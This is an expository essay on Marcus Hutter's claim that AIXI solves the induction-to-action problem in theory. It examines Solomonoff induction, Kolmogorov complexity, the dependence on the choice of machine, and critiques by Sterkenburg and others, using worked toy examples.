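# The induction, prediction, decision and action problem, and the claim that only computation remains

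## What the problem is and what solving it in theory means

The induction, prediction, decision and action problem is how an agent should use what it has observed to choose what to do next when it does not know in advance how its surroundings work. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a trading program. The problem belongs to the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence, but parts of it are much older. Philosophers have long argued over how past observations can justify a general rule, and statisticians and economists have their own theories of forecasting and choice. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described how the four steps depend on one another. Intelligent actions rest on informed decisions, and good decisions need predictions. Predictions typically come from models of the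 environment, which the agent builds from past observations by induction.

Hutter called solving all four "a daunting (some even claim impossible) task", but within a page he declared it done, at least in theory. He wrote that a single formal agent, which he calls AIXI, solves all the conceptual problems and that "only" computational problems remain (the quotation marks are his). In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he repeated the chain from induction to action almost word for word and again concluded that theory had overcome it. A conceptual problem is to say exactly what the right answer would be, and a computational problem is to find that answer with limited time and memory. Most disputes about Hutter's claim are about where to draw the line between the two.

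### The four steps

Hutter's lecture slides, *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, illustrate all four steps with one example. Induction is finding a model of the world economy, and prediction is using that model to forecast the stock market. Decision is choosing between stocks and bonds. Action is making the trade, which moves the market if it is large enough.

Induction looks hard because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many rules. Hutter illustrates this with the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16. The obvious rule is n², which gives 25 as the next number. But n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also fits, because the added term is zero for the first four numbers, and it gives 49 next. Multiplying the added term by any other number gives yet another rule, so the data cannot settle the choice. Most people pick n² because it is simpler, but that requires a definition of "simpler". The same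 difficulty arises in modelling the world economy, where the data are worse.

Prediction takes more than calculation when several rules are still possible or when the rule itself involves chance, though it may seem to be mere calculation once an agent has settled on a rule. Hutter asks how likely it is that the sun will not rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for 5000 years. The record contains no failures, so simple counting gives a probability of zero, a certainty that no record can justify. Any other probability must be based partly on something other than the record.

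A decision needs a forecast and a measure of what the outcomes are worth. In one example, stocks gain 10 per cent in a good year and lose 10 per cent in a bad one, while bonds pay 3 per cent either way. If the chance of a good year is 0.6, stocks return 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 per cent on average, and an investor who cares only about the average should buy bonds. If the chance is 0.7, stocks return 4 per cent on average, and the same investor should buy stocks. An error in the forecast can therefore lead to the wrong choice. It can also be hard to settle what the outcomes are worth, as it is for the doctor in another of Hutter's examples, who must choose between irradiating a tumour and removing it.

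Carrying out the decision is easy in some of the settings Hutter calls passive, where the action does not noticeably affect what happens next. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, and a small trade does not noticeably change the price of a share. In reactive settings, the action influences what happens next. The wrong treatment may kill the patient, and one bad move may lose a chess player the game. If a fund forecasts a price from past data and then buys enough shares to push the price up, it changes the conditions on which its forecast relied and never finds out what the price would have been otherwise. Hutter describes the analysis of reactive settings as "immensely more involved" than that of passive ones.

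### Agents, environments and programs

To state the problem exactly, Hutter reduces all of this to a loop. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment (whatever receives the action) returns an observation and a reward. For a robot, the action might be moving a limb and the observation a camera image. The reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. Nonzero rewards can be very rare. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and the agent's task is to follow a policy that collects as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

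A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For a fair die, it assigns 1/6 to each face. In Hutter's framework, an environment is a distribution that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. For example, a box might have two levers, where the left one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, the right one does so with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. An agent that knows these probabilities should press the right lever every time, but one that doesn't has to learn from its own presses, and pressing the left lever gives it no information about the right one.

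Hutter says that an unknown environment may be anything a computer program could produce, and he uses the Turing machine to make this precise. Alan Turing described this idealised computer in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, a machine moves along the row and writes one more stroke at the end. A universal Turing machine takes the rule table of any other machine as part of its input and carries it out, much as one laptop can run any program. Few people doubt that Turing machines can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure, though this is a thesis about what "procedure" means, not a theorem.

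A function is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer. Squaring a number is computable, and so is testing whether a number is prime. The halting problem is the standard example of a well-defined question that no program can answer in every case. The problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops. Suppose some program H always gave the correct answer. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it stops exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

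One can still get a weaker kind of answer by guessing that the program runs forever, starting it, and changing the guess if it stops. The guess ends up right in every case and changes at most once, but while the program is still running, one can't tell whether the guess will change. An answer is limit-computable if a program can reach it this way, through guesses that eventually settle without any signal that they have settled. According to Hutter, AIXI's actions are limit-computable, and this affects how far his favourite kind of comparison, with games, can be taken.

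### Chess as the model case

In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, audiences in Europe and America paid to watch the Mechanical Turk, a figure at a cabinet that appeared to play chess by clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe set out to expose it in an 1836 essay, which Pollin (1997) reprints in *April 1836 (Texts)*. Comparing the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, Poe argued that one can imagine wheels carrying out a calculation because each step follows inevitably from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move necessarily follows from the previous one, and the opponent's will disrupts any fixed sequence. He concluded that the Turk was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else". There was indeed a chess player inside the Turk, but Poe was wrong to think that no machine could play chess.

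In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon showed how a perfect move can, in theory, always be found. The procedure lists every legal move from the current position, every reply to each, and so on until each line of play ends, as it must, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. It marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, and then works backwards. A position with White to move is a win for White if at least one move leads to a position already marked as a win for White. If Black is to move, every move must lead to such a position. Repeating this step back to the current position identifies a perfect move. The opponent's free choice is not the obstacle Poe thought it was, because the procedure covers every move the opponent could make.

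Nobody could run this procedure. Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 10¹²⁰ lines of play over a game of 40 moves a side. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own numbers give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. He therefore described a second procedure, which searches a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by rules of thumb, such as counting a queen as nine pawns.

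Shannon also found a flaw in Poe's reasoning that bears on Hutter's claim. Poe had noticed that the Turk sometimes lost, and took this as proof of a human operator. He argued that a true machine would always win, because whoever had found the principle for winning one game could extend it to all of them. Shannon called this a non sequitur, since a machine that wins occasionally is far easier to build than one that always wins. But Poe had limited his point to "the principle of the operations necessary", and he was not far off about that. The procedure for perfect chess is, if anything, shorter to state than the one for tolerable chess, but Poe didn't account for how much computation it would take to run.

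Shannon supplied what *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI safety research website the Alignment Forum, calls an "unbounded solution", a method that would work given unlimited computing power. A "bounded" solution works on real computers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years after Shannon's paper, and closing the gap took several new ideas as well as faster machines. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless argues in *Mechanical Turk (example)* that the unbounded solution is a real achievement. In his view, someone who cannot state a program that would solve a problem even in principle is confused about what kind of work the problem requires. But the solution has to be an actual program. A paper that defined perfect chess as choosing the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and gave that quantity a Greek letter, would not solve chess even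 in principle, because nobody could write the part of the program that computes it.

Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) draws the same parallel between chess and intelligence in general, using Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI rests. A commenter, gjm, objected that Shannon's complete search is enormous but finite, whereas Solomonoff's method needs infinite computation. A sceptic about thinking machines could therefore answer that no possible technology would ever run it, a reply that was not available to a sceptic about chess machines. Shannon had also described a program that real hardware could run, and gjm thinks that program refuted Poe. The objection seems right, though it does not show that Solomonoff or Hutter failed to define the right answer. It does show that "only computational problems remain" is a much weaker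 statement about AIXI than about chess. Another reader added that an unbounded solution need not even point towards a practical one. A computer can sort a list by trying every possible order until it finds one that is sorted, but nobody would learn much about good sorting methods from that.

Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because it is already a challenge to say exactly what those problems are. Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and its goal are "sharply defined". Driving has no list of the situations a road can contain, no rule for what may follow each of them, and no agreed rate for trading delay against risk, so a programmer with an infinitely fast computer would not know what to have it search. Hutter proposes AIXI as the missing definition. The environment can be any that a program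 can produce, and the score is total reward. The definition does not specify which car trips deserve a high reward, so someone still has to arrange for the agent to receive the right rewards.

In the 2009 paper, Hutter uses two comparisons to show how much he thinks a definition is worth. He calls quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of electrons and light, a complete theory of all chemical processes, although chemists cannot calculate most reactions from it. The ZFC axioms solved the conceptual problems of sets, including Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Both are good precedents for separating what is true from what anyone can work out. But physicists accept quantum electrodynamics because measurements support it, and mathematicians accept ZFC because it blocks the known paradoxes and lets them continue their work. A definition of ideal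 intelligence needs a comparable reason for accepting it.

### The claim as four premises

Hutter does not lay his argument out as numbered steps, but it needs all of the following.

1. Intelligent behaviour is directed at goals and consists of induction, prediction, decision and action. Hutter's wording is cautious: most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be put as maximising some reward. A heading on the web page for his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) is blunter, "No Intelligence without Goals".

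2. Each step has an exact solution. For induction and prediction Hutter relies on the universal prior, which gives every program a starting weight according to its length. For decision and action he relies on the equations of the mathematician Richard Bellman, which yield the best plan when the agent knows the environment's probabilities.

3. The solutions combine into one agent. AIXI plans as Bellman prescribed, with the universal prior standing in for the probabilities it does not know. This does not follow from the success of the parts. The strong guarantees for Solomonoff's method concern passive settings, Bellman's concern known environments, and AIXI has to act in environments that are both reactive and unknown.

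4. What remains is computation. This fails if some question about what the right answer is stays open after the definition. It would also lose most of its interest if getting from AIXI to a program that runs took ideas as deep as the ones Hutter counts as finished.

In the introduction to the 2009 paper, Hutter wrote that for the combined agent, unlike for induction, "victory cannot be claimed yet". He and others had proved AIXI optimal in some senses, but there was still no convincing notion of optimality, and the results on how well the agent learns were much weaker than in passive settings. Later in the paper he ranked what "optimal" should mean for such an agent as the most important, least defined and probably hardest of the open questions about optimality. In 2012 he still reported that some candidate notions were weaker than one would like and that others were too strong for any agent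 to satisfy.

This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement, about a page later, that the theory solves all conceptual problems. If nobody can yet say in what sense an agent should be optimal, a conceptual gap remains. Hutter mentions an "easy way out", which is to regard AIXI as optimal by construction because it picks the actions with the highest expected reward, given its prior. Theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows the true environment would then measure how much reward AIXI loses by not knowing that environment, and would no longer have to prove that AIXI is the right agent. This position is coherent, but it makes the case for AIXI depend entirely on the prior.

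## How induction turns observations into weighted hypotheses

If the case for AIXI depends on its prior, it would be convenient to read the prior off from experience. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can do this. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic does not support the assumption, because a world in which bread turns poisonous tomorrow involves no contradiction. Experience supports it only in a circle, since the fact that the future has resembled the past until now is one more fact about the past. Hume did not advise anyone to stop eating bread. He thought that habit produces the expectation and that reasoning plays no part in it. (Karl Popper later replied that science has no need of induction at all.)

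In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman showed that Hume's missing assumption would not be enough even if it were true. A thing is "grue" if it is green until the end of 2050 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until then and green afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but they make different predictions for 2051. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition includes a date, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", which in their language means grue until the end of 2050 and bleen afterwards. Hutter lists the puzzle among the problems a theory of induction has to solve, and notes that which hypothesis looks simpler depends on the vocabulary.

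*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version of the puzzle for AI safety. It calls an answer "saferous" if it is safe while some condition that held throughout training still holds, and dangerous once that condition fails. Developers who train a system on safe answers have trained it just as much on saferous ones. The paper mainly uses Hume and Goodman, though, to turn both of their puzzles into a matter of counting.

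### Counting the rules that fit

An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. Someone observes three of its values: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Each of the sixteen unseen inputs could have any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the observations, about 288 quintillion. Fixing f(0) at any one value leaves the other fifteen unseen values free, so 19¹⁵ functions remain, about 15 quintillion. This number is the same for every value of f(0), so counting the functions that fit gives no reason to prefer any answer. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them have any given value at any given unseen input. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems, because a learner that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others.

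A statistician who starts with equal weights on all the functions therefore learns nothing about the unseen inputs. After the three observations, each possible value of f(0) still has probability 1/19. Testing doesn't help either. If the statistician randomly picks functions that fit the observations until one also passes a test on a few held-out inputs, that function's values on all other unseen inputs are still random.

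Most people would guess f(x) = x, but statistical learning theory's preference for small classes of rules doesn't single out that guess. The theory favors small classes because a large class can fit anything. The straight lines ax + b, which include f(x) = x, form a class of only 361 rules when we keep just the remainder after division by 19, but so do the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This second class includes x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), which also fits the data, by the same trick that continued Hutter's 1, 4, 9, 16 with 49, but gives 9 for the input 0. The second class looks rigged, but its size can't be the reason for rejecting it. A general preference for low powers of x doesn't solve the problem either, because rounding down to the nearest ten is a simple rule that polynomials of low degree fit very badly.

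Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that experience with earlier problems cannot reveal which kinds of rule to expect. Each of the 19¹⁹ functions can be given a number. A series of problems is then a function that maps each problem's position in the series to the number of its solution, and predicting the next solution means predicting an unseen value of that function. However many problems one has solved, the possible continuations are spread evenly over all 19¹⁹ solutions to the next problem.

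The same reasoning applies to evolution. In a hypothetical infinite population, each creature has one built-in function and survives the day only if its output equals that day's input. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three inputs correctly. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, 1 in 19 of the survivors will live through a test on 0, which is no better than chance. Selection here is mathematically the same as statistical updating on data, and neither can produce a bias that was absent at the start.

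This does not prove that learning is impossible or that equal weights are right. Equal weighting is itself a strong assumption that what we have seen carries no information about what we have not. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that someone who knew all the laws of physics but gave equal weight to every possible state of the universe could never draw a useful conclusion about their surroundings. Learning requires unequal weights, and those have to come from somewhere other than the data.

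### Programs as hypotheses

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed choosing one set of unequal weights in advance and using it for every problem. His proposal is easiest to follow as a series of decisions.

One decision is to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations. Hutter credits this principle to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, though *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the attribution to a 1992 article by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who formulated the principle in Epicurus's name. The practical reason is that a hypothesis with zero weight stays at zero whatever is observed later.

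With infinitely many hypotheses, the weights cannot all be equal, because any fixed positive weight, repeated without end, adds up to more than 1. Solomonoff decides which hypotheses get more weight by using Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits. The razor is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, but Hutter (2010), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, dates it back at least to Aristotle. Ockham would keep only the simplest hypothesis, while Solomonoff also keeps the complicated ones and gives them smaller weights.

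Bayes's rule then updates the weights using the observations. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The weights before the data are called the prior, and the weights afterwards are called the posterior.

For Solomonoff, a hypothesis is a program for a universal Turing machine, and its simplicity is measured by its length in bits. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The encoding of programs must let the machine recognise where each one ends, so that no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

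Andrey Kolmogorov, working independently, used the same idea to measure the complexity of a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a machine U is

K(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = x.

A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. Solomonoff's universal prior gives the string x the weight

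M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts a program only up to the point where it has printed x, so adding useless bits at the end does not produce extra entries. M(x) is also the probability that the machine's output will begin with x if its program is chosen by coin tosses. Short programs dominate the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). The probability that a given symbol comes next is M of the string with that symbol added, divided by M of the string so far.

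The same prior can be written as a weighted average over probabilistic hypotheses, such as "a fair coin". Each hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The probabilities that M gives to the possible next symbols can add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs print a few symbols and then stop printing.

### Three hypotheses and five observations

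As a toy example, suppose we observe 11111 and have three hypotheses. In some language, "always 1" takes 2 bits to write, "a fair coin" takes 4 bits, and "1 five times, then 0" takes 5 bits.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior weight | Probability of 11111 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 128/512 | 0.883 |
| Fair coin | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/512 | 0.007 |
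| 1 five times, then 0 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 16/512 | 0.110 |

The three products add up to 145/512, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. The rest of the prior weight belongs to other programs, which the example leaves out. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.883 plus half of 0.007, or about 0.886.

After five 1s, "always 1" has 128 times the weight of the fair coin, up from four times at the start. Its weight relative to "1 five times, then 0" is still 8 to 1, because both hypotheses predicted all five symbols perfectly. The preference for "always 1" over this second hypothesis therefore comes entirely from the prior. It is the same as the preference for green over grue, with the change of colour set for just after the fifth emerald.

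Suppose another language describes "1 five times, then 0" in 2 bits and "always 1" in 5, with everything else unchanged. The two posteriors swap, so "1 five times, then 0" now has 0.883 and "always 1" has 0.110, and the probability of another 1 drops to about 0.114. Two people with the same data and the same rule for updating would bet heavily against each other, only because they describe their hypotheses in different languages. If the sixth symbol is a 1, they will come to agree, since that rules out "1 five times, then 0" in both languages. But a third language could give "1 six times, then 0" the short description, which could lead to the same disagreement about the seventh symbol.

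Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and others found a limit to this damage, now called the invariance theorem. If U and V are two universal machines, there is a constant c such that the complexities they assign to any string x differ by at most c. This is because a program for U can begin with an interpreter, code that makes U behave like V, and continue with the program V would have used. The interpreter adds its own length to the program, and that length does not depend on x. In the example, switching languages changes the complexity of each of the two hypotheses that traded places by 3 bits.

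How reassuring the theorem is depends on whether one fixes the machines or the string first. Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes two machines and lets the string grow, their complexities per symbol converge, because the constant that bounds the difference becomes negligible relative to the string's length. If one fixes the string and then chooses the machines, the gap can be as large as one likes, because a machine can be designed to produce any particular string from a very short program. The ratio between the string's prior probabilities under the two machines can likewise be anything. Even for two fixed machines, the theorem does not imply that their predictions converge on every sequence.

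Hutter accepted much of this in 2010. He wrote that the choice of machine is irrelevant in the long run but "seriously hinders applications to 'small' problems", and he called the search for a unique best machine the most important open problem in the theory of algorithmic randomness. He described Markus Müller's attempt to find one as "remarkable" in 2009 and as "remarkable but failed" in 2010.

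A computer with unlimited time could calculate the posterior for every program in either of the two languages above, but this would not determine which language to start from. The choice of machine is therefore a conceptual problem rather than a computational one, and Hutter's claim that only computation remains was too strong even for induction alone. A bad choice of machine may matter little after enough observations, but it can do lasting harm if an agent has to act before then.

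### Confirming a law about every case

The universal prior does solve some problems that more conventional priors have. Suppose a statistician wants to know what fraction of all ravens are black. She has no reason to favour any fraction, so she spreads her prior evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1. After she sees n ravens, all of them black, the probability that the next one is black is (n+1)/(n+2), which is 0.999 for n = 1000. But the law "all ravens are black" is true only if the fraction is exactly 1, and her prior gives any single value probability zero. Updating multiplies that zero by some factor, so no number of black ravens can raise it. The effect shows in longer forecasts, where the probability that the next N ravens are all black is (n+1)/(n+N+1). After 1000 black ravens, this is about a half for the next 1000 and about 0.001 for the next million, and it approaches zero as N grows.

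Under the universal prior, a law that every observation is the same corresponds to a short program, like "always 1" in the example. It therefore starts with a positive weight, which observations can raise. Suppose the law that all ravens are black has a prior weight of 1/1000, and the rest is spread evenly over the fractions as before. The even spread gives n black ravens in a row a probability of 1/(n+1). After 1000 black ravens, the law has a posterior of about one half, and after a million, about 0.999.

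The statistician could have assigned positive weight to the fraction 1 by hand, but she would have to know beforehand which laws deserve such weight. The universal prior gives positive weight to every hypothesis that a program can compute, whether or not anybody has thought of it. This also helps with the problem of old evidence, another item on Hutter's list. Astronomers had measured the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein found the theory that explains it, and it is unclear what prior a Bayesian should give to a theory proposed after its data are known. If the list of hypotheses includes every computable theory from the start, each one has a prior before the data are seen. Someone still has to find the theory, and the prior doesn't help with that.

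Another defect of an even spread is that it depends on the choice of scale. If the fraction of black ravens is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its square is not, so two statisticians who both claim to have no opinion can disagree. Under the universal prior, changing the scale only adds a short conversion program, so the weights change by at most a constant factor, though the size of that factor again depends on the machine.

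### Does the theory support Ockham's razor?

In 2010 Hutter concluded from this that simple explanations are more likely to lead to correct predictions, and that science is the application of Ockham's razor. He expected convincing AI researchers and philosophers to be "a matter of a decade or so". In 2026 Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, published a detailed argument that the theory does not support Ockham's razor.

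His argument depends on which property of the universal prior guarantees good forecasts. Researchers usually score a probabilistic forecast by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast that gave the outcome probability 1 has a loss of 0, and one that gave it probability one half has a loss of 1 bit. A weighted average of hypotheses gives the data at least w times the probability that any single hypothesis of weight w gives it. Its total loss can therefore exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most −log₂ w bits, however long the sequence. If the world goes on producing 1s, the average in the toy example loses at most 2 bits more than "always 1" does in the first language, and at most 5 bits more in the second. Because the extra loss is limited, the forecasts eventually become good in both languages. The proof requires the true hypothesis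 to have positive weight, but it doesn't require short hypotheses to have more weight than long ones.

Sterkenburg adds that the link with short programs is optional. Suppose the universal machine's input comes from tosses of a biased coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten. A program's weight then depends on how many 1s it contains, and a long program made mostly of 1s can outweigh a short one made of 0s. Yet he proved in earlier work that, across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields the same set of priors as the fair one. Each of these priors can be described as a preference for short programs, but equally well without mentioning length.

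A defender can correctly reply that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Fewer than 1000 hypotheses can each have a weight above 1/1000, so in any language all sufficiently long programs must weigh less than any given short one. But this holds for every prior over an infinite list of hypotheses, including one that gives "grue" more weight than "green". It does not help in choosing between two particular hypotheses, so it does not answer Sterkenburg's criticism.

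Sterkenburg is just as doubtful about treating the universal prior as a "gold standard" (Solomonoff's phrase) for practical methods to approximate. There are infinitely many such priors, and for any computable method one can choose a machine that makes it count as an approximation. He thinks the advice then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" One study he criticizes, published in 2025 by Chris Mingard and colleagues, found that neural networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. Sterkenburg accepts that this bias may help to explain why networks do well on new data. But he argues that, if so, it is because this particular bias suits the data people give to networks, and that calling it an approximation of the universal prior adds nothing to the explanation.

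### Simplicity relative to what one knows

Ebtekar and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "simplicity" has become a catch-all for any preference, since one can turn any prior into a code that gives the favoured hypotheses short descriptions. They cite Sterkenburg for the point that anyone who appeals to low complexity must say what it is low relative to, and why. Their answer, which borrows from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, is to replace simplicity with accessibility.

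How much it takes to point to something depends on what one already has. The text of *Hamlet* is a long string, but a compressed file is shorter, a command that downloads the play is shorter still, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything one already has an information vantage point. Formally, it is a universal machine U together with an unlimited tape q, which holds all the background information and which any program can read. The prior Mq is the universal prior for that combination. It gives more weight to programs that are short given q, so a huge piece of software can have a large weight if a short command fetches it.

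In the example with 19 inputs, this explains why the two classes of 361 rules are not on a par. It is easy to write a program that selects f(x) = x as soon as it receives f(4) = 4, but a program can select the cubic rival before receiving all three values only if the programmer builds in information equivalent to those values.

Their main theorem compares Mq with any rival predictor p on any data x:

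loss of Mq − loss of p ≤ I(p : x, given q) + a constant.

The left side is the regret, the extra log loss from using Mq instead of the rival. I is the information about the data x that the rival's code p adds to q, measured by how many bits shorter the description of x gets when one has p as well as q. A universal prior with p on its tape does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant, because its programs can run p. Adding q to the tape increases the loss by at most another constant. So, up to a constant, the regret is at most the gain from having p as well as q, which is I.

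A predictor that contains next season's football results will easily beat Mq, and its I is large. A predictor that contains an endless supply of random digits has an infinitely long code, but its I is small because the digits carry no information about the data. An older bound used the complexity of the predictor's whole code, so it is infinite in this second case and gives no guarantee.

A second theorem limits how anyone could find a good rival. If a short program r writes the rival's code, with or without random numbers, the expected value of I is at most the length of r plus a constant. A short procedure therefore cannot be expected to produce much information about data it has not seen. More text does not help by itself either. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of all possible 410-page books. One of those books contains next year's results, but directions to it would be about as long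 as the results.

### How far the bound goes

Ebtekar and colleagues say that nobody can be sure Mq will predict accurately. If the sun fails to rise tomorrow, Mq will suffer a heavy loss, and so will every rival method that lacked advance information. The theorem therefore does not answer Hume's question. It shows that a person could not have done much better by using the same information differently. Sterkenburg describes a similar, older strategy by Hans Reichenbach, who tried to defend induction by arguing that it succeeds wherever any method could. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer comparing Mq with rival methods to the more common approach of bounding its loss by the complexity of whatever produces the data, because one's vantage point restricts the methods one can use but not the world.

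This improves on appealing to simplicity alone, but the constant still depends on U. One proposal is for everyone to agree on a machine with a natural connection to physics, chosen so that the special machines used in the proofs have short interpreters on it. Interpreters for the languages people prefer to write in can go on the tape q. The exact choice of machine is then said to matter little, which seems right for large amounts of data but not for the five observations 11111. Giving every symbol a probability of one half yields a total log loss of 5 bits, so a bound with a constant of 5 bits or more still allows predictions worse than coin flipping.

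A vantage point does not fully determine the forecast either. Suppose someone has watched a million 0s go by. If these are the beginning of the sequence Mq is predicting, Mq assigns a probability close to 1 to the next symbol being 0. If they are instead on the tape q as background, and prediction starts afresh, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed level no matter how many more 0s one adds to the tape. The first arrangement limits total loss over a lifetime and the second limits loss on each new task, but neither theorem helps one decide which matters more.

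The guarantee also covers only log loss. It fails if one counts mistakes instead, because Hilary Putnam showed how to construct a sequence that a given predictor gets wrong at every step. This holds even when the predictor's rivals are as crude as "always 0" and "always 1". Mq is also incomputable, so it is itself inaccessible from every vantage point. The paper proposes using it as a benchmark. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background, and the paper suggests asking whether Mq would make the same mistake with the same training pictures. If so, the remedy is better data, and if not, a better algorithm may exist. The distinction is useful, though nobody can run Mq to find out which case applies.

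Given these limits, the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Sterkenburg starts from what he calls the establishment view among Bayesians, that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely. Ebtekar and colleagues put those assumptions on the tape q and prove that, given the tape, favouring short programs is a safe way to hedge. This result supports a modest version of Ockham's razor, relative to what one already knows, but not Hutter's earlier claim that simple explanations are more likely to predict correctly.

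### Averaging over machines

If no single universal machine is the right one, one option is to use all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) averages the universal priors of all universal machines, using a "hyperprior" that gives each machine a weight. Young proves that the priors produced this way are exactly the universal priors of individual machines. As he acknowledges, this replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a hyperprior.

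In the toy example, averaging the two languages with equal weights gives "always 1" and "1 five times, then 0" the same prior, and after 11111 each has a posterior of 0.497. This removes the bias, but it also makes the forecast useless, because the next symbol is about equally likely to be 1 or 0. To get a useful forecast, someone has to trust one language more than the other.

The hierarchy does add a way to learn that trust from separate sequences. Suppose an earlier sequence was 111111. The first language gave it a probability of about 0.25 and the second about 0.03, so Bayes's rule changes their weights from 0.5 each to 0.886 and 0.114. When a new sequence begins 11111, "always 1" now gets a posterior of 0.795. Young proves that the excess loss over a whole collection of sequences is at most minus the logarithm of the weight that the hyperprior gave to their true source. This limit does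 not grow with the collection, so the average excess per sequence shrinks towards zero as sequences are added.

Solved problems are informative here because Young assumes that the sequences are independent products of one source, so their order does not matter. The counting argument, which seemed to show that solved problems could not be informative, allowed the next problem to have nothing to do with the earlier ones. Young motivates his assumption with a theorem of Bruno de Finetti about data whose order is irrelevant, but he assumes without proof that a computable version holds for the kind of distributions he uses. The starting weights also matter. If the hyperprior favours the second language by a million to one, the first language has the greater weight only after seven earlier runs of six 1s.

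## How prediction works when the source is unknown

Once the observations have set the weights of the hypotheses, it is tempting to pick the heaviest one and treat it as true. Someone who wants an explanation has to do something like this, but a forecaster does not. Hutter separates the two tasks: the aim of induction is a model that explains the data, while the aim of prediction is only to say what comes next. A predictor can therefore keep every hypothesis and average their forecasts:

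probability that the next symbol is a = the sum, over all hypotheses ν, of (current weight of ν) × (probability ν gives to a).

When the next symbol arrives, Bayes's rule updates the weights of the hypotheses. In the example with three hypotheses, the average forecast after 11111 gave another 1 a probability of about 0.886. A forecaster who had picked "always 1" would give it a probability of 1. If the sixth symbol is a 0, that forecaster's log loss is infinite. The average forecast's loss is 3.1 bits, and after the update "1 five times, then 0" has 97 per cent of the weight.

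### Why the mixture never falls far behind

As the previous section noted, the mixture's total loss can exceed that of a hypothesis with prior weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. The mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum with no negative terms, and one of the terms is w times the hypothesis's probability, so the sum is at least that large. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the bound on total loss, because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply and so their losses add.

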